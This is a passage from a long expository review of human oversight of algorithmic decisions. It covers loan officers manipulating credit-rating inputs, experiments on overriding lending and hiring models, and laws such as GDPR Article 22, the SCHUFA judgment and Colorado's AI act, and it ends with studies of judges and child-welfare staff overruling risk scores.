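Officers might have been correcting honest mistakes in other cases, so Berg and colleagues examined when officers requested new ratings. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in response to the financial crisis but left officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, officers requested an average of 2.09 ratings for applications that started at 14, which just passed, and 3.23 for those that started at 15. The jump then moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 ratings at 11 and 2.76 at 12, which would not have happened if officers had only been correcting typing errors.

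Loans at the cut-off defaulted more often when the officer had requested more than two ratings. Before 2009, 12.15% of these loans defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two ratings. After the change, the rates were 10.11% and 7.83%. Away from the cut-off, the number of ratings requested made no significant difference. This suggests that officers were not changing applicants' figures to save reliable people from unfair refusals, because those loans should have performed about as well as others with the same final rating.

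Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they reduced an applicant's debts or costs. The bank required documents for income and assets, but an officer could lower an applicant's recorded debts by leaving one out. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimated that officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

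Loan officers at this bank had considerable influence over who got a loan. Their discretion had moved to data entry, where nobody asked for a reason, as Crozier's theory of bureaucracy would predict. Every loan in the official records had a passing rating, so the records show no approvals against the system's advice, and by the usual measures the bank had completely automated its refusals. Auditors need the history of every rating to detect the officers' influence, and so do researchers who want to measure the cut-off's effect by comparing applicants on either side of it.

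Pay can also make officers rely more on a score. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a bank began to pay some of its loan officers by the volume they lent. These officers made 31% more loans and gave more weight to hard information, meaning facts that are easy to record and check. The approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper, but their default rate rose by 24%. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that the officers had overlooked unfavourable information about applicants that they could have learned in other ways. A change in pay could therefore turn a score from a supplement to an officer's judgement into something close to a replacement for it.

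### Lenders who could adjust the recommendation

In the studies of volume pay, either discretion or the lack of it had bad results. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders receive explicit permission to adjust an algorithm's output. The lenders were 428 companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. The firm Credit2B used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time, and recommended how much credit to extend. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, far too many to assess from scratch.

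At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit. Credit2B invited them to use it if they had information about a customer that was missing from the model's data. The other half saw the recommendation as before.

The slider gave lenders no new information about their customers, and most could already depart from the recommendation to some extent. But many companies required a Credit2B report before approving a loan, and some employees needed a senior manager's permission to deviate. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report itself, so the report now matched the lender's judgment. The gap between recommended and actual credit grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others.

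Lenders with the slider made many small cuts to credit and fewer, larger increases, often for customers the model had rated as risky. They did not extend more credit in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. Their customers' credit scores from another agency also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The lenders' adjustments made no detectable difference to payment by customers that were publicly listed or active on social media, and made payment worse among customers with many other suppliers. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk with this last group to win business, and orders did rise by 68% more for lenders with the slider. A model that predicts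 only late payment cannot weigh that risk against extra sales, although a lender that gives credit too freely might offer the same explanation.

These results suggest that the old procedure had constrained the lenders, and that some of the judgement it suppressed was useful. But the slider came with an email, an online seminar and a banner that encouraged lenders to use their own knowledge, so some lenders may always have been free to deviate and needed only a reminder. A third group that got the encouragement without the slider would have separated the effect of the slider from that of the encouragement.

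The study has other weaknesses. Credit2B did not record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers inferred it from the amounts lent. The main measure of default was a bill that became up to 30 days late, which is much milder than a loan a bank never recovers. The researchers chose which groups of customers to compare after the experiment had begun, though they based the choice on earlier theories of lending. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

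### Machine-learning underwriting and the people who remain

*Rise of the Machines* compares people with an algorithm directly, in a randomised experiment on car loans. It reports that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their results declined on riskier and more complicated ones, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

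This is awkward for lenders that automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to people. It doesn't necessarily contradict Costello and colleagues, who compared a model alone with one that people could adjust. A car-loan underwriter may also know less about an applicant than a supplier knows about a customer of several years. The algorithm's advantage was larger near thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so incentives may explain part of that advantage, as they did at the European bank.

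*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation on small-business lending, describes a Chinese firm in Zhejiang whose staff made every lending decision from 2016 to 2020. An AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then loan officers returned to make decisions based on its recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more to profits when a decision involved more soft information, such as an impression of the owner, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

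A lender's instructions on how to treat recommendations also affect its loan officers' decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by information systems researcher Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

The Zhejiang company's return to human officers shows that lenders don't always move towards full automation, but one company is little evidence about the industry. None of these studies estimates what share of loan applications a person still reviews. Lenders could easily publish that figure, since they know how many applications fall in the review band. They would also need to report how often the reviewer's decision differed from the one the model would have made alone.

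### What a lender never learns about the people it refuses

Lenders improve their models by comparing predictions with repayments, but they can do this only for people who got a loan. Suppose the lender in the earlier example believes that the 300 applicants below 600 have a 20% chance of default, when the true figure is 8%. At $400 for each good loan and $3,600 for each bad one, these applicants would have earned it $80 each on average. It refuses them all, and nothing in its records reveals the mistake. If it had underestimated the risk of people it approved, it would soon have noticed from missed payments.

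The next version of the model will therefore correct the second kind of error and may repeat the first. Statisticians can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from approved ones with similar records, but this assumes the two groups are alike in everything the records leave out. Overrides provide some real repayments from below the cut-off, but officers choose the most promising applicants for overrides, so their repayments are weak evidence of how others below the cut-off would behave.

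The lender could find out by approving a random sample of 100 refused applicants. It should expect about 20 defaults if its model is right and about eight if the true rate is 8%. If the model is right, the test would cost about $40,000, because these loans would lose an average of $400 each. Smaller loans would reduce the cost. Lenders may reasonably decline to run such a test, but then they can't claim that their records prove the refusals correct.

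The same gap limits research on loan officers. Costello and colleagues note that most lending data do not identify good borrowers whom lenders turned away. They could not observe refusals, so in one check they had to assume that a customer who disappeared from the data had been refused credit. None of the lending studies described here measured how many refused applicants would have repaid.

Refusal can also affect an applicant's next attempt. Someone who cannot borrow cannot build a record of repaying, so another lender may see too little history to give them a good score. This can happen even if the first score was accurate, but if it was wrong, the second lender may repeat the mistake for what looks like an independent reason.

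### Prices and predictions that change behaviour

A prediction can also affect the people who get loans. Repaying $10,000 over three years costs about $313 a month at 8% interest and $372 at 20%. A borrower who can spare $340 a month can afford the loan only at the lower rate. A high-risk rating that leads to the higher rate could therefore cause the default it predicted, which is the kind of self-fulfilment Birhane warns about. The lender would then count the default as evidence that its model was right.

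The experiments above do not measure this effect. Berg and colleagues' bank charged more to borrowers with worse ratings, so a higher default rate among them could reflect their circumstances, the price or both. Costello and colleagues' trade loans carried no interest. To isolate the effect, a lender would have to randomly assign different rates to people with the same score after they had agreed to borrow. If the rates were set earlier, a high rate might drive away applicants with better alternatives and leave a riskier group.

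Simply telling people their score may also change what they do. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this in an online game with 566 participants as borrowers. An investor could keep ten units of money or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 and could return any amount or nothing. Each unit was worth ten cents. A machine-learning model predicted from borrowers' questionnaire answers whether they would return more than ten units.

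Borrowers who were told of no prediction returned an average of 12.15 units. Those who learned that the model had predicted they would return more than ten, and that the investor knew this, returned 13.45. Those who learned that it had predicted ten or less, and that the investor had invested anyway, returned 9.13. Each borrower stated what they would do under both predictions before learning their own, so the researchers could compare the two responses from the same person.

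Wrong predictions had the largest effect. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to identify people who generally return favours. They returned 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when they learned that the model had predicted they would return little and that the investor knew this. People less inclined to return favours gave back 12.46 units instead of 9.41 when the model predicted they would return more.

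Part of the effect seems to come from the prediction serving as a reference point, since borrowers with an unfavourable prediction returned less, 10.45 units, even when they knew that the investor had not seen it. Returns fell further, to 9.13, when borrowers learned that the investor had seen the prediction and invested anyway. These borrowers also thought the investor expected less than six units back, compared with over 12 without a prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that they took the investor's decision as a convenient sign that the investor didn't mind losing money. Borrowers did not react this way when the investor had gone against a prediction from human experts.

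If real borrowers behave similarly, an officer who approves someone despite the score, and tells them so, could make default more likely. The effect may well be smaller than in the game, where borrowers had signed no contract and faced no penalty for keeping everything. People who default on a real loan can lose their car and their access to credit. Asking participants to respond to both predictions may also have suggested that their answers should differ.

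A lender could test this on loans already approved by telling a random half of the borrowers their rating immediately and the rest a year later. If borrowers with poor ratings missed more payments when they knew their rating, that would be evidence that the rating affects repayment as well as predicting it.

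## When the law counts a decision as human

The EU's highest court has treated a credit score as a decision in itself, even though a bank that receives a low score can still approve the loan. Under other laws, a refusal would count as a human decision if someone at the bank had considered the application. The difference matters to applicants because rights to an explanation or a review often apply only when a machine has made the decision or come close enough to making it.

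Some lawmakers define "close enough" by what the reviewer did, and others by how much the output counted. To compare their definitions, suppose software scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 50. A recruiter sees each score next to the applicant's résumé and takes about 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation. She may override it without giving a reason, and does so for 2% of recommended rejections. Her 20 seconds is longer than the recruiters in The Ladders' study usually spent on a résumé.

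### "Based solely" and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

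European regulators don't read "solely" literally, so the invented process could count as solely automated even though a person confirms every rejection. Their guidance, quoted in Green (2022), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The recruiter has the authority, so whether a rejection is solely automated depends on what she does with her 20 seconds. It probably is if she reads only the score, but probably isn't if she checks the résumé for something the software tends to miss.

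In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to the company that produces a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

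The Court of Justice had to establish that there was a decision, that it rested solely on automated processing, and that it had a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. On the score's effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks drew "strongly" on it and almost always refused the loan when it was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies.

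The Court of Justice of the European Union also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacked the information to do so. The applicant might then get no explanation from either company.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the conclusion relies on the German court's factual finding about low scores. That finding has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because the banks might have refused many of these applicants anyway over their incomes and debts. The judges did not say what percentage counts as "almost all", or what happens if a bank follows low scores but ignores high ones.

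In the hypothetical process, 98% of low scores lead to rejection. If an outside vendor calculates the scores, the vendor may therefore be making automated decisions under the SCHUFA reasoning, however carefully the recruiter reads the applications. It is uncertain whether courts will extend the judgment from lending to hiring, but Article 22 is not limited to credit, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making.

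### What the reviewer has to do

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new test came into force in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The recruiter's rejections rely heavily on profiling, so they probably count as solely automated unless she makes her own assessment. Under the act, an employer generally no longer needs one of the GDPR's special grounds for such decisions, provided that it informs applicants and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The special grounds are still needed for decisions that involve sensitive data, such as health records.

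California's privacy regulations are more specific about the reviewer. Under their definition, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), automated decision-making technology must "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter has that authority, but she does not count as involved if she looks only at the score.

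A March 2024 draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) would have covered more employers because it included scores that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. The process would have been covered even if the recruiter read every résumé carefully, as long as the score remained one of her main reasons. The final wording lets the employer avoid the rules by giving her time to read the file and teaching her what the score means. That would help applicants, though it wouldn't stop the score from influencing her. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, a deadline that National Law Review reported while the rules were awaiting approval.

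### How much the output has to count

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Those employers must have the software audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The city's later rule narrowed the meaning of "substantially assist," as JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* explains. The law applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer could therefore avoid the law by giving a score 30% of the weight and the résumé and interview 35% each. But if most candidates have similar résumés and interviews, the score will still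 determine who gets the job.

The recruiter has no formula for weighing the score against the résumé. If she reads only the score, the law applies. If she reads both, someone has to work out which mattered more to her. Asking her may not help, because in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, biased recommendations often changed people's choices even when they called the recommendations unimportant.

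Colorado's test is the broadest of the five. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed a replacement for the state's AI act on 14 May 2026. The old act covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, while the new act covers tools that "materially influence" one, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless it is delayed by a legal challenge from x.AI, which was still pending when the governor signed the act.

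The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines material influence in two parts. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone decides. The second part could be read strictly, so that an applicant would have to show that the result would have been different without the score, which nobody can observe for one person. On a looser reading, scoring applicants for a recruiter who uses the scores is enough. The looser reading fits the list of examples better, and the attorney general may issue rules with presumptions and objective indicators to settle the point.

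The table applies the five tests to three versions of the recruiter's work. "Covered" means the process is automated enough for the law's duties to apply.

| Law | She reads only the score | She reads the file, and the score counts most | She reads the file, and the résumé counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered | Probably not covered, but the vendor's scoring may be | Probably not covered |
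| UK | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if she understands the score | Not covered, if she understands the score |
| New York City | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless the score overrules her |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

An employer can avoid the European and Californian rules by improving its human review, or by making a poor review look thorough. Colorado's act applies to the tool however careful the review is or appears. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must also explain what role the tool played and how the applicant can use their rights under the act. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

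That review must come from a trained person who can change the decision, considers the underlying evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". The recruiter's 20-second look would probably not qualify. The last condition is hard to enforce because a high rate of agreement with the software would not prove that she defers to it.

The act also leaves gaps. Applicants can have incorrect personal data corrected, but not a score or prediction. They gain no new right to sue, and the attorney general, who enforces the act, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Software used only to summarise information for a human reviewer is exempt. A candidate may therefore lose a job because an interview summary left out their best experience, and the employer may not have to explain the tool's part in the decision.

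### Doctors who sign for insurers

The Colorado General Assembly largely exempted health insurers and healthcare providers from the main duties, except when they act as employers. Separate rules apply to insurers, and these often restrict the grounds for a refusal as well as who may make it.

Medicare's regulations for private insurers require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. The insurer must consider the patient's medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In guidance issued in February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

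Suppose a physician takes 20 seconds to confirm that coverage should end on the predicted day. If she sees only the forecast, the insurer has broken the rule even though a qualified human signed the refusal. If she also has a coordinator's short summary of the notes that supports the forecast, the refusal may formally comply. The rule sets no minimum time, so an investigator would have to find out which documents she opened.

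Since January 2025, a similar California law has applied to the health plans the state regulates. Only a licensed clinician may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances, and software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from making a refusal "wholly or partly" with an automated system. "Partly" could cover a physician who relies on a forecast as one reason among several, whereas "solely" would not. Neither law generally helps Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

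### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the conditions under which people review a system's output. It treats software that filters job applications or assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Providers can claim an exemption for a tool that does not materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants does.

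Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system if necessary, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer or lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The employer or lender must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

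The recruiter has the authority, but she may not have the necessary support if her employer expects her to deal with 180 applicants an hour, which leaves at most 20 seconds for each. The employer could comply with most of these requirements by training her and warning her about automation bias, but knowing about the bias does not guarantee that she will catch mistakes. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, even trained doctors scored lower when the AI's advice contained errors.

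These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit. Until then, an applicant in the EU who wants to challenge the recruiter's 20-second review has to rely mainly on the GDPR, employment law and anti-discrimination law.

### Whether the vendor is responsible

US discrimination law applies to both human and automated decisions, so the main dispute is over who is liable for a rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

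Like SCHUFA, Workday argued that its clients made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, if employers had handed over part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants, Workday could be liable for how it did that job. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants by its own criteria. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim.

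Neither ruling decides whether Workday's software discriminated. That will require evidence of how its recommendations affected people of different ages and how employers used those recommendations. If recruiters reviewed the rejected applicants with an open mind, Workday could argue that it was not responsible for the result. Records of which files recruiters opened, and how long they spent on each, would therefore help both sides.

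### Green's case against relying on oversight

Most of these laws assume that a person with enough authority, information and training will improve the decision. Green disputes this. He surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight offered guidance and ten concerned controversial risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement.

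He thinks the restrictions on solely automated decisions achieve the least, because a person already makes the final decision in many of the most disputed government systems. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding a reviewer who does very little. Most of these laws let people request a human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about the right and can wait for the result.

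Real discretion doesn't reliably help either, according to Green. Police in London believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk assessment tools, but mostly to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. In several places they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

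The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the output, understand how the algorithm works and consider all the relevant information. Green doubts all three. People often disagree with the output in the wrong cases. In several experiments, explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more, and in one, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. Automation bias persists after training. Green and Chen found that even people who don't defer to a score may give more weight to whatever it measures.

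This evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that adding a reviewer makes an algorithm safe, but it doesn't show that people are generally useless as a check. The emergency doctors whom Alur and colleagues studied had information that the risk score lacked, and late payments fell among the trade lenders whom Costello and colleagues allowed to adjust credit recommendations. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The comparison also matters, because a person who overrides a good model badly may do worse than the model alone but better than they would have without it.

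Green's second objection is that oversight policies make faulty tools acceptable. He cites the Loomis case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS risk score. Green argues that a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so using one is pointless if it must not change any. The court could answer that a score may properly influence some sentences even if it did not influence this one, but it gave judges no way to tell proper influence from improper influence.

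Green also criticizes guidance that treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. If an agency distrusts a tool enough to want staff to override it regularly, he thinks it should improve the tool or stop using it. Asking for more overrides also encourages reviewers to aim for a target. The recruiter could raise her override rate from 2% to 10% by picking extra applicants at random, which would make the process look more human without improving her decisions.

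### Blame for the nearest person

Green also argues that oversight lets the people who chose a system shift blame to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that the technology had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some of the blame, but they had not decided to buy the system or to use it almost entirely on Black suspects.

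Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the moral and legal blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

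The recruiter is in a similar position. Her name is on every rejection, but other people chose the software, the cut-off and the number of applicants she must handle each day. If she starts spending two minutes on each file, she will get through a sixth as many applicants and may have to explain why. If a rejected applicant later wins a discrimination case, her employer can point out that she was free to override every score.

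Legislators can make it harder for companies to shift blame. Colorado law requires courts in discrimination cases to divide fault between the company that built a tool and the one that used it, according to what each did wrong. It also voids contracts between the two that would protect either from liability for its own discrimination, though either company can still publicly blame its own staff.

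### Institutional oversight

Green proposes judging the institution before anyone uses the algorithm. A government agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, and could not use one that violates basic rights, however accurate. For other algorithms, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make a decision almost alone if little discretion is needed, while an unreliable one should have no role in a decision that needs a great deal. Between these extremes, people should decide without the algorithm unless experiments show that it improves their decisions.

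The agency would run those experiments first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep checking how staff respond to it, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written case before the agency could begin. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

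The most useful part of Green's proposal is that an agency would have to test how people and the algorithm perform together before using it, which none of the 41 documents required. Public approval would be harder to transfer to private companies, because an employer has no elected council and may reasonably object to publishing how it selects staff. A regulator could review the experiments instead, or require employers to keep the results for a court. Small employers could hardly run their own experiments, so the vendor would have to test its tool with recruiters from several clients. The test also has to measure the harm in question, since a tool might improve decisions on average and still make recruiters worse at judging people with unusual careers.

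### Reasons to keep a person

If people are unreliable at correcting algorithms, another reason to employ them as reviewers is that applicants can ask them for an explanation and respond to it. Explanation alone does not require a human decision-maker, since US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons whether an officer or a computer refused them. But if the lender lets a loan officer reopen the case, she can also tell the applicant whether a new payslip would change the decision, which the applicant cannot learn from a list of reasons.

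Appeals offer a stronger reason for human review, because a person can recognise that a fact matters even if the model's designers made no room for it. This argument favours a reviewer who hears from the applicant and sees new evidence, unlike the recruiter who has 20 seconds. The timing of the review also matters. Medicare insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-home refusals they reconsidered in the federal inspectors' sample, but few patients or doctors had appealed.

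Some decisions also need a moral judgement. Green doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision, but he accepts the argument that individual justice requires a human decision where ethics and context matter. Solove and Matsumi argue that a court cannot learn from past data how much a defendant's risk should count. A judge can give reasons for the weight chosen, and a higher court can review them. Ranking applicants for a warehouse job by how soon they can start requires much less moral judgement, and a well-tested program could probably do it alone.

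Having someone to hold responsible is a reason to keep a person in a decision only if that person controls enough of it to deserve the responsibility. A recruiter can fairly answer for ignoring an obvious error in a file she had time to read. Her manager should answer for the time limit and the cut-off, and the vendor for its claims about the score. If only the recruiter signs, it is easy to find someone to blame, but that doesn't help a rejected applicant find out who could have decided otherwise.

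## How to make disagreement possible, and whether it improves decisions

Giving a reviewer the power to overrule a tool helps only if she overrules it in the right cases. In studies of real overrides, hiring managers and most judges made worse decisions when they overruled a tool, but staff on a child welfare hotline caught many of their tool's mistakes.

### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they preferred. New employees stayed about 25% longer after the companies introduced the test. This mattered because the typical employee left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were spent in paid training.

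Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each better-graded applicant a manager passed over when hiring someone. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants. If three green applicants and two lower-graded yellow applicants compete for two jobs, hiring both yellows produces the maximum of six exceptions, because each yellow is hired over three greens. Hiring one yellow and one green passes over two greens once, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

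The 445 managers made about 91,000 hires with the test. When managers at the same location chose from similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

Some of these exceptions may not have been overrides, because the records do not show whether green applicants had turned down an offer. But the result was similar when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job. They also compared people hired as exceptions with better-graded applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, and that 4% difference could be due to chance. At the companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting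 shorter service in exchange for higher productivity.

Managers decided for themselves how often to make exceptions, so some unrecorded difference between them could still explain part of the result. They also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

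### Judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how bail judges in a large US city override a tool's recommendations. The tool predicts the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released, and recommends release or detention. The judges must release most defendants while limiting this risk.

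A lenient judge will see more missed hearings than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risky defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The judge had detained some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers estimated this from cases that other judges decided. When a lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a certain score, the behaviour of those defendants indicates how similar defendants whom a strict judge detained would have behaved.

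On average, judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose whom to override. About 90% did worse than the tool, but the other 10% did better.

The good judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate would not have identified them. They had no more experience than the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. Angelova and colleagues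 describe this evidence about the judges' reasoning as suggestive.

### Hotline staff who saw the wrong score

Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. When the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool flags the report, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

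For over a year, a software fault fed the model zeros in place of some facts about families, so many reports displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to test whether staff simply followed the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a case, compared with 15% in the second. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those the model had flagged by mistake.

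In a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova point out that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with scores that were too low seem to have been more serious already, so the comparison can't measure precisely how much staff corrected for the fault. It still shows that they didn't follow the score blindly. The flag may have had more influence than the score. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a report if the tool had flagged it by mistake, but there were only 41 such reports, too few to be sure.

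### Why the results differ

The judges and managers overruled tools that worked as intended, while the hotline staff overruled one that was missing data. The staff could find the correct facts in the county's records and had also taken the call. People may be good at noticing when a score is based on wrong facts but bad at improving on a score based on correct ones. Costello and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because the trade lenders' adjustments helped mainly with customers about whom the model had little data.

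The studies also measure success differently. By Hoffman and colleagues' measure, a manager who hires a red-graded applicant to give them a chance has made a mistake if the applicant soon leaves, even if the employer approved of the reason. This objection is weaker for the bail study, which uses the outcome that judges are legally required to consider. The hotline study relies partly on whether the county opened a case, which is another official's judgement and not proof that a child was in danger.

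The verdict on the hotline staff also depends on how success is defined. Using the tool, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of nine percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the gap would have been 15 points if the county had investigated only the reports with the highest scores. Anyone who wants a smaller racial gap will count this in favour of the staff's overrides, but it doesn't show that the staff chose the right families to investigate.

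### Testing whether a person adds information

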